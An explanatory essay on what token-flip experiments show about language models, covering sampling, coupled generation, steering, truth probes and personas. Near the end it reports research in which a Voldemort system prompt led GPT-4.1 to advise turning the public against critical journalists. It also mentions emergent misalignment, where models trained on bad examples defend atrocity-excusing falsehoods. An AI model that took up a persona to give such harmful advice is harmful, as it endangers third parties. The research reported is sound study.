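Many experiments take the first token of a model's reply as its answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this method on six chat models. They compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability to the answer the model wrote out. On survey questions, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B-chat and far less often for the 70B version. On MMLU, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for Llama-2-7B-chat.

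The main reason is that a chat model may start with "Sure" or decline to answer. If "Sure" has a probability of 95%, "C" 2% and "A" 1%, the shortcut records C, even though the model will most likely start with "Sure" and may then answer A. Telling the models to start with a letter usually reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it. Showing them a sample answer, "Answer: C", increased the mismatch for most models. With that sample, Llama-2-70B-chat's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

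A token-flip experiment covers the whole vocabulary, so it would at least show that "Sure" ranks first. But a top-ranked option letter can also be misleading. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is a valid option but is used only as an article.

Current models can have the same problem. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a short note and a multiple-choice question, then asked how many of 100 people who had read only the note would answer correctly. The reply had to be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and Qwen3-4B ranked a letter first on 118 of 120 prompts. In one case its full reply was "A", then "50" on the next line. The five permitted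 numbers had a median combined probability of about $10^{-15}$ at the first position.

Deleting the quoted instruction stopped all three Qwen3 models tested from ranking a letter first on any of 64 items. A token-flip experiment using this edit would find a flip rate close to 100%. But a flip from "A" to "5" may mean only that the model has skipped the quoted question, and its forecast could be 50 with or without the instruction.

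Guo and colleagues addressed this by beginning the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that the forecast came next. For the Qwen3 models, this raised the forecasts' average AUC for predicting whether a reader would be right from 0.49 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Letting the model write full replies to a sample of prompts still helps to check that the position being tested contains the answer.

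A flip between "The" and "It" often matters even less, because both words can begin the same answer. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its GSM8K solutions with the token at a chosen rank. The top-ranked token, with an average probability of 65.3%, led to a correct answer 87.69% of the time. The token at rank 20, with an average probability of about 0.001%, did so 85.41% of the time. Solutions that began with the rank-20 token did vary more in meaning, even after Kim and No removed that token from the text.

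Averages can be similar even when results on individual problems change. If the two sets of errors didn't overlap, about 27% of problems would switch between right and wrong. Some openings do commit the model to a way of solving the problem. *LoopCD* (2026), which proposes a new decoding method, includes a case where the first token changed from "The" to "4". The original solution began by describing a piece of wire and reached the right answer, while the new one began by converting feet to inches and got it wrong. The decoding method can also alter later tokens, so the first token may not be the only cause of the error. Resampling after each of the two openings would show whether a particular flip matters.

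### Flips under sampling

Greedy decoding can turn a tiny change in probability into a different token. Suppose an edit to the context lowers one token's probability from 51% to 49% and raises another's from 49% to 51%. Greedy decoding picks the first token in every baseline run and the second in every altered run, whereas sampling picks each about half the time in both contexts.

Two independent samples differ 50.02% of the time when one comes from each context, and 49.98% of the time when both come from the baseline. Someone who ran each prompt once and saw different tokens would therefore learn almost nothing about the edit.

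Under sampling, the effect on the final answer is small too, even at a fork. Suppose the first token leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and the edit affects nothing else. Accuracy then falls from 60.6% to 59.4%. This 1.2-point drop is the 2 points of probability that moved from the first token to the second, multiplied by the 60-point difference in their accuracy. Under greedy decoding, the same flip could turn a right answer into a wrong one every time.

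Conversely, a large change in probability that causes no flip can alter sampled replies much more. Greedy text may also be unlike what users usually see. If the top token has a probability of .45 at every step, as in an example from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a sampled text will match the greedy text for ten tokens only about once in 3,000 runs.

### Sharing the random numbers

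To measure an edit's effect under sampling, the experimenter can use the same random numbers in both contexts. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max method, which picks

$$\arg\max_v \,[\, \ln p(v) + g_v \,]$$

where each $g_v$ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution. Over many draws, this picks every token with exactly its probability $p(v)$. The experimenter stores the numbers, or the generator's state, and reuses them with the probabilities from the other context.

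In the 51/49 example, the baseline run outputs the first token when $g_2 - g_1$ is below $\ln(.51/.49)$, about 0.04, and the altered run outputs it when $g_2 - g_1$ is below -0.04. The two runs therefore differ only when $g_2 - g_1$ lies between these limits, which happens in 2% of draws. This equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the lowest rate of disagreement any pairing of the samples can achieve.

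The method also has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that an edit can switch the pick from A to B only if it raises B's probability relative to A's. Suppose the baseline probabilities are .6 for A and .4 for B, and the program picks A. If the edit raises A to .7, the program will pick A again.

Sharing the numbers can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In the example where accuracy falls by 1.2 points, detecting the drop at two standard errors would take about 13,300 independent runs in each context. With shared numbers, about 360 pairs would be enough, because 98% of pairs are identical and contribute no noise. In practice the reduction is smaller, since an edit usually affects many positions. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared different models instead of different contexts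 and needed up to 75% fewer samples. They also showed that sharing the numbers leaves each model's output distribution unchanged, so on benchmark questions it lowers the variance of the difference in accuracy without changing its expected value.

Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on a story that Llama 3 8B-Instruct had written about a Captain Lyra. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the original random numbers, it matched the original for more than a full sentence, then diverged and ended happily instead of sadly. The random numbers were the same, so they can't explain the different ending. But this was only one set of random numbers, and another might have produced the same ending for both names.

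When the experimenter restarts a reply halfway through, the random generator must resume from its state at that position. Reusing the seed, the number that starts the generator, would give the new run the random numbers that belonged to the beginning. If both replies start from their first token, the same seed works as long as the software draws the same quantity of random numbers at each step. If one reply later gains an extra word, the numbers no longer line up with the same points in the text, and pairing the replies this way becomes less useful.

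The replies also depend on the pairing method, since different samplers with the same probabilities can produce different pairs. The experimenter should therefore choose the sampler beforehand and repeat the comparison with many seeds.

Shared random numbers can be used whether the text between the changed token and the answer is kept fixed or regenerated. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records, then changed a person's sex and regenerated the income. To measure the direct effect of the change, they kept every entry between sex and income fixed, including occupation. To measure the total effect, they let the model regenerate those entries too. In both cases, most incomes stayed the same or fell when a man became a woman, and stayed the same or rose when a woman became a man. The changes in income varied more when the model also regenerated the intermediate entries.

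## What a flip does and does not establish about the model

Suppose a model continues "The planets move around the" with "Sun", and adding the instruction "Answer as Aristotle." flips the next token to "Earth". Someone might conclude that the instruction affected the output, that the model now believes the planets circle the Earth, or that it will keep answering as Aristotle. These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence. The table lists five common claims, from weakest to strongest.

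| Claim | Another explanation for the flip | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on the edit | Rounding reversed a near tie | The same flip in 32-bit arithmetic |
| The output depends on the edit's meaning | Copying, added length or odd wording | Rewordings cause the flip, and similar words with a different meaning do not |
| A particular internal process carries the effect | Several processes contribute, or the patch disrupted the network | Changing that process reverses flips on new prompts, and control patches do not |
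| The model's belief changed | The model is producing what a character would say | It defends the claim, reasons from it and represents it differently inside |
| The model entered a lasting persona | The instruction is still in the context and affects each new token | The behaviour spreads to other topics and outlasts the instruction |

The claims can be established out of order. Niu and colleagues traced part of contextual entrainment to particular attention heads, even though random words with no relevant meaning also cause it.

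### Dependence on the edit and on its meaning

Once the experimenter has ruled out rounding as the cause, a flip shows that the output depends on the edit, but only for one model, one pair of texts and one position. The same instruction might not cause a flip when placed before another question.

To claim that a flip reflects the meaning of the context, an experimenter has to rule out that the model copied the answer from the prompt. One way is to make an edit whose expected answer isn't in the prompt, as with "Spanish" in the earlier question about Argentina.

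*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) uses arithmetic questions that come close to such a test. In one example, the context states that 5 = 9 and the question is (5 + 1)/2, so the answer changes from 3 to 5. But 5 already appears twice in the prompt. A context stating that 5 = 7 would be better, because the answer would be 4, which isn't in the prompt.

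The models did considerably worse on arithmetic than on the factual questions they had been trained on. They were also generally better at following a context that stated the answer outright than one that changed a step in the calculation. Some of what looks like sensitivity to meaning may therefore be copying the answer from the context.

### When nothing flips

If "Sun" stays in first place, the instruction may still have affected the model. The prediction is unaffected only if every token keeps the same probability.

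Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, designed the targeted persuasion score to detect shifts that greedy decoding hides. The experimenter first chooses a target distribution $\sigma$, such as one that gives a particular answer a probability of 1. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the model's distributions in the baseline and altered contexts, the score is

$$\text{TPS} = W(p_A, \sigma) - W(p_B, \sigma)$$

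$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move between answers to turn one distribution into another. The experimenter sets the distance between each pair of answers. A positive score means the edit moved the model toward the target.

In the basic version, all probability moved to the target answer has a weight of 1, so the score equals the target's probability in the altered context minus its probability in the baseline. Suppose the question is about Brazil's official language, and the altered context adds the claim that it is French. If "Portuguese" falls from 95% to 55% and "French" rises from 1% to 41%, "Portuguese" still ranks first, so there is no flip, but the score is 0.40.

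Nguyen and colleagues tried this on 500 questions about official languages with Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct. Scores were generally higher when the greedy answer switched to the one in the context. But some contexts had high scores even though the greedy answer didn't match the one in the context.

A second version suits ratings because it gives more weight to moves between distant ratings. Suppose a model rates a film 7 with 60% probability and 8 with 40%. After the edit, it rates the film 7 with 60% probability and 2 with 40%. The top rating is still 7, but the average has fallen from 7.4 to 5.0. On a scale from 0 to 9 with 0 as the target, the score is 2.4/9, or about 0.27.

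Nguyen and colleagues used this version to study where a dissenting review has the most influence. For each film, they put one negative review among nine positive ones and tried it in all ten positions. In four sizes of Qwen-2.5, the negative review had more effect at the start or end than in the middle. The greedy ratings didn't show this pattern.

A small average effect can also hide large effects on individual items. In another test, Qwen-2.5 7B placed sentences from British party manifestos on a left-right scale, with and without technical definitions in the prompt. For sentences on social issues, the definitions moved the model's ratings toward the experts' by an average of only 0.011, but with a standard deviation of about 0.31. The definitions had sizeable effects on individual sentences, but these effects mostly cancelled out in the average.

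The score requires a finite list of answers. Nguyen and colleagues calculated it from the next token alone, so it can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token. It can also miss a flip. If the model always gives a rating of 5 in the baseline, and gives 3 or 7 with equal probability after the edit, the average rating is 5 both times. With a target of 0 or 9, the score would be zero even though 5 no longer ranks first.

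In practice, an experimenter can show only that an effect is probably small. For example, zero flips on 300 independent prompts are compatible with a true flip rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. It helps to choose a limit beforehand, such as a total variation distance of 0.01, and report how often the edit's effect exceeded it.

### A switch between context and memory

The main experiment by Minder and colleagues is good evidence that some flips share an internal mechanism. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", a question about the same fact, and an instruction either to use the statement or to ignore it. Changing only the instruction from "use" to "ignore" changed the correct answer from "London" to "Paris". This is close to a token-flip experiment, although Minder and colleagues scored whole answers under greedy decoding.

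They measured pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions. A model that always answered "London" would score zero. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of the task and then kept its weights fixed. Patching the output of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16 reliably switched the model between the two answers.

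They then searched layer 16 for a single direction that would have the same effect. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $h$ is the model's vector at the last token, the intervention is

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^{\mathsf{T}}h)\,u + c\,u$$

This intervention replaces the component of $h$ along $u$ with a chosen amount $c$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The experiment used $c = 6$ for following the context and $c = -6$ for answering from memory. With the instruction deleted from the prompt, the intervention achieved a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the unmodified model with the instruction.

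The same two numbers worked across many questions with different answers, so the direction can't simply stand for "London" or "Paris". This result is more general than that of Thavarasa and Sukumar, whose directions switched "dog" and "cat" but not "fox" and "owl".

The direction also worked in related models:

| Llama-3.1-8B model | Pair accuracy when steered along the same direction |
|---|---|
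| Fine-tuned on the task | 83% |
| Instruction-tuned, with no training on the task | 73% |
| Base model, with ten examples in the prompt | Above 83% |
| Base model, with no examples | 0% |

The 73% shows that fine-tuning on the task didn't create the mechanism from nothing. Minder and colleagues attribute the 0% to the base model's lack of training in following instructions. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

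Steering shows that changing the activation along $u$ can cause a flip, but not that a given edit caused its flip through $u$. To check, the experimenter can measure the activation's component along $u$ in both contexts, then run the altered context with that component set to its baseline value. If the original top-1 token returns, and changes of the same size along other directions do not bring it back, the edit probably caused the flip through $u$.

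Later tests suggest that a single direction is too simple when context and memory can also agree or complement each other. Along one direction, moving toward the context always means moving away from memory, so a middle value could mean that both support the answer or that neither does. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, tested questions where the two sources agreed, complemented each other or conflicted. Along a single direction, the values for these cases overlapped and centred near zero. Two directions, one for each source, separated the cases in three models.

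Islam and colleagues also used the two directions to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 450 replies that should have relied on supplied documents. A larger model judged that 243 of the replies contained unsupported claims without steering. Adjusting both directions reduced this to 193. Strengthening the context direction alone reduced it only to 221, and the reported p-value of 0.048 seems too low, since a standard comparison of 243 and 221 out of 450 gives about 0.14. They accept that the memory direction does not fully explain such errors.

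Other work tests how far such directions generalise. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that the success of steering code-writing models varied with the task and with whether the aim was to favour context or memory. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) derives a direction from the average difference between prompts with and without a conflicting context, and presents it as generalising across knowledge conflicts.

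### Whether the model's belief changed

What counts as a change of belief depends partly on what a belief is. On a dispositional view, believing that the planets circle the Earth means being disposed to speak and act accordingly in many different situations. On a representational view, it also requires an internal state that stands for this claim and guides what the believer says and does.

The dispositional view is practical because an experimenter can measure a model's dispositions to produce tokens without knowing how the network works, just as we attribute beliefs to people without looking inside their heads. But the flip from "Sun" to "Earth" is one response to one prompt, which is far too little to establish a general disposition.

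Changing the context does not change the model's weights, so the model was already disposed to answer "Earth" when told to answer as Aristotle. Someone who takes the dispositional view can still say the model believes different things in different conversations, but should then show that it responds consistently throughout the conversation with the changed context.

The argument for requiring an internal representation is that a performer can say the same words as a believer. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives the example of Roberta, who plays a Ruthless Queen in Dungeons and Dragons. Her lines come from her beliefs about how the Queen would behave and her wish to keep up the pretence. A supporter of the dispositional view can reply that Roberta behaves differently when the game stops, so enough behavioural tests would distinguish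 her from a real queen. Such tests are harder to use on a model, because asking it to drop the character is another change of context.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines both behaviour and internal representations. It uses "belief" as shorthand, without claiming that models literally have beliefs, and cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs in order to predict what it will do.

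Their internal measure was a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations for 800 true and 800 false statements. They applied it to the activations at the last token of new statements. For each of 15 characters, some famous people and some typical figures of a period, they wrote 120 falsehoods that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light.

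Only two of their methods kept the weights fixed, as a token-flip experiment does. One used a system prompt describing the character, and the other placed biographical examples in the context. With the system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the character in every answer about its identity, but the probe's scores shifted only slightly in the character's favour. For all 15 characters, the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed rose relative to those of falsehoods it would have rejected, but didn't reach the range of true statements.

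The probe can detect larger changes. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave more widely. On the probe's scale, this training moved falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities 28% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Fine-tuning on a historical character moved that character's false beliefs only 5% of the way. These figures compare models with different weights, so they help check the probe but aren't evidence about prompts.

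The behavioural test made the model assert a false claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model fine-tuned on a character defended the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, and prompting alone led to a lower rate. The misaligned model defended its falsehoods 56% of the time. The character models were more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

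A truth probe may respond to something other than truth, such as how plausible a statement sounds. This is especially a problem here because the characters' false beliefs were once respectable. Sturgeon and colleagues trained the probe on plain text and used it on chat conversations. In Llama 3.3 70B, it still separated true from false statements well at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. A test at those earlier layers could find no change merely because the probe doesn't work there.

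In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger internal changes without altering the weights. They trained a similar classifier on Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with both possible answers. The training data included an "opposite day" conversation, in which the model is supposed to give wrong answers, so that the classifier wouldn't just learn which answer the model was about to give.

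They then replayed conversations in which the model appeared to say strange things. In one, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Afterwards, the classifier's scores for questions about chakras had reversed, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones, while its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

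Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, although it looks like the internal evidence that the representational view requires. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the model took each side. If a reversed score meant a changed belief, the model's beliefs would have changed with every change of speaker. A science-fiction story had much less effect than a conversation in which the claims seemed to come from the model itself.

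The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly gave the model a description of a character and tested a user's statements. Lampinen and colleagues used conversations in which the model had already taken a position, and tested the model's own answers. Where the statement appears probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn.

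Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and couldn't verify that the representations they measured caused the answers. Their results still show that a direction tracking facts in a short prompt may stop tracking them later in a conversation. A probe score therefore depends on context, as the top-1 token does, and can't by itself establish what the model believes.

The case for a change of belief would be stronger if the model also gave the new answer under different wordings, defended it and used it to solve other problems. Its internal representation of the claim should change too, and reversing that change should restore the old answers. Even then, someone who thinks only a being with a mind can have beliefs may not accept that the model's belief changed.

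### Whether a persona lasts

A new conversation without the instruction starts from the same model as before. Within a conversation, a persona may seem to persist because the instruction is still in the context and the model can use it again for each new token.

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether a patch could replace that text. One set of prompts combined a persona, such as a doctor or a chef, with a task, such as reviewing a plan. Xu measured how the persona alone and the task alone changed the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, then added the two changes. When Xu put this sum in place of the real activations at the last token of the full prompt, the predictions for the next ten tokens stayed fairly close to the originals, with a median KL divergence of 0.229 at layer 14.

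The persona description was still in the prompt during that test. Xu then replaced it with "a thoughtful person" and tried to restore the persona with patches:

| Patch at the last prompt token | Median KL divergence from the persona's own predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 3.05 |
| Sum of the persona and task changes, layer 14 | 2.84 |
| Exact activations from the persona run, layer 14 | 2.64 |
| Sum of the changes, nine layers from 6 to 22 | 3.01 |

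Even patching in the exact activations closed only about 13% of the gap. A patch at the last token can therefore supply much of what the model needs to predict the next token without sustaining the persona over the next ten tokens.

Xu also counted replies that contained words typical of the persona, such as "symptoms" for the doctor. With the full prompt, 16 of 24 replies contained at least one. The count fell only to 15 when Xu subtracted the persona's contribution at the last token, but to one when Xu deleted the persona description. This suggests that the model kept using the description as it generated the reply. The study has a single author and used small models, so it would be worth repeating with larger ones.

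A model can also adopt a character's name without adopting much else. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 30 test prompts, has GPT-4.1 score the replies, and measures how firmly the model presents itself as the character and how much its answers on moral and harmful topics change.

Researchers used several methods to make GPT-4.1 play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. With either in-context examples or a two-sentence system prompt, neither of which changes the weights, the model said it was Voldemort. The researchers then asked it how a leader could silence critical journalists. In the sample replies, the model refused after the in-context examples, but after the system prompt it advised turning the public against the journalists. GPT-4o strongly adopted another persona, called Spiral, but still refused all 40 harmful requests.

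A flip on "Who are you?" would therefore be weak evidence of how the model will behave. There may not even be a flip, because the answers "I am Lord Voldemort" and "I am an AI model" both start with "I am".

Berczi and colleagues describe their test as work in progress. Most of the setups had only eight samples per test prompt, and the results depended heavily on wording. For example, one model fine-tuned to act as Voldemort explained away its modern knowledge in character at a rate of 0.94 when asked leading questions, but 0.55 when asked open ones. Their measure of changed behaviour mainly covers harmful answers, so a model could fully adopt Marie Curie's values and still score near zero.

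To test whether a persona lasts, an experimenter can let the model answer several questions in character, delete the instruction and then ask about something unrelated. The in-character replies are still in the context, so a second version of the test should replace them with neutral replies of similar length and content. If the persona continues only when the in-character replies remain, the model is probably continuing the style of the conversation. If it also continues after neutral replies, the experimenter should check for other traces of the persona, such as activations that the software stored before the instruction was deleted.
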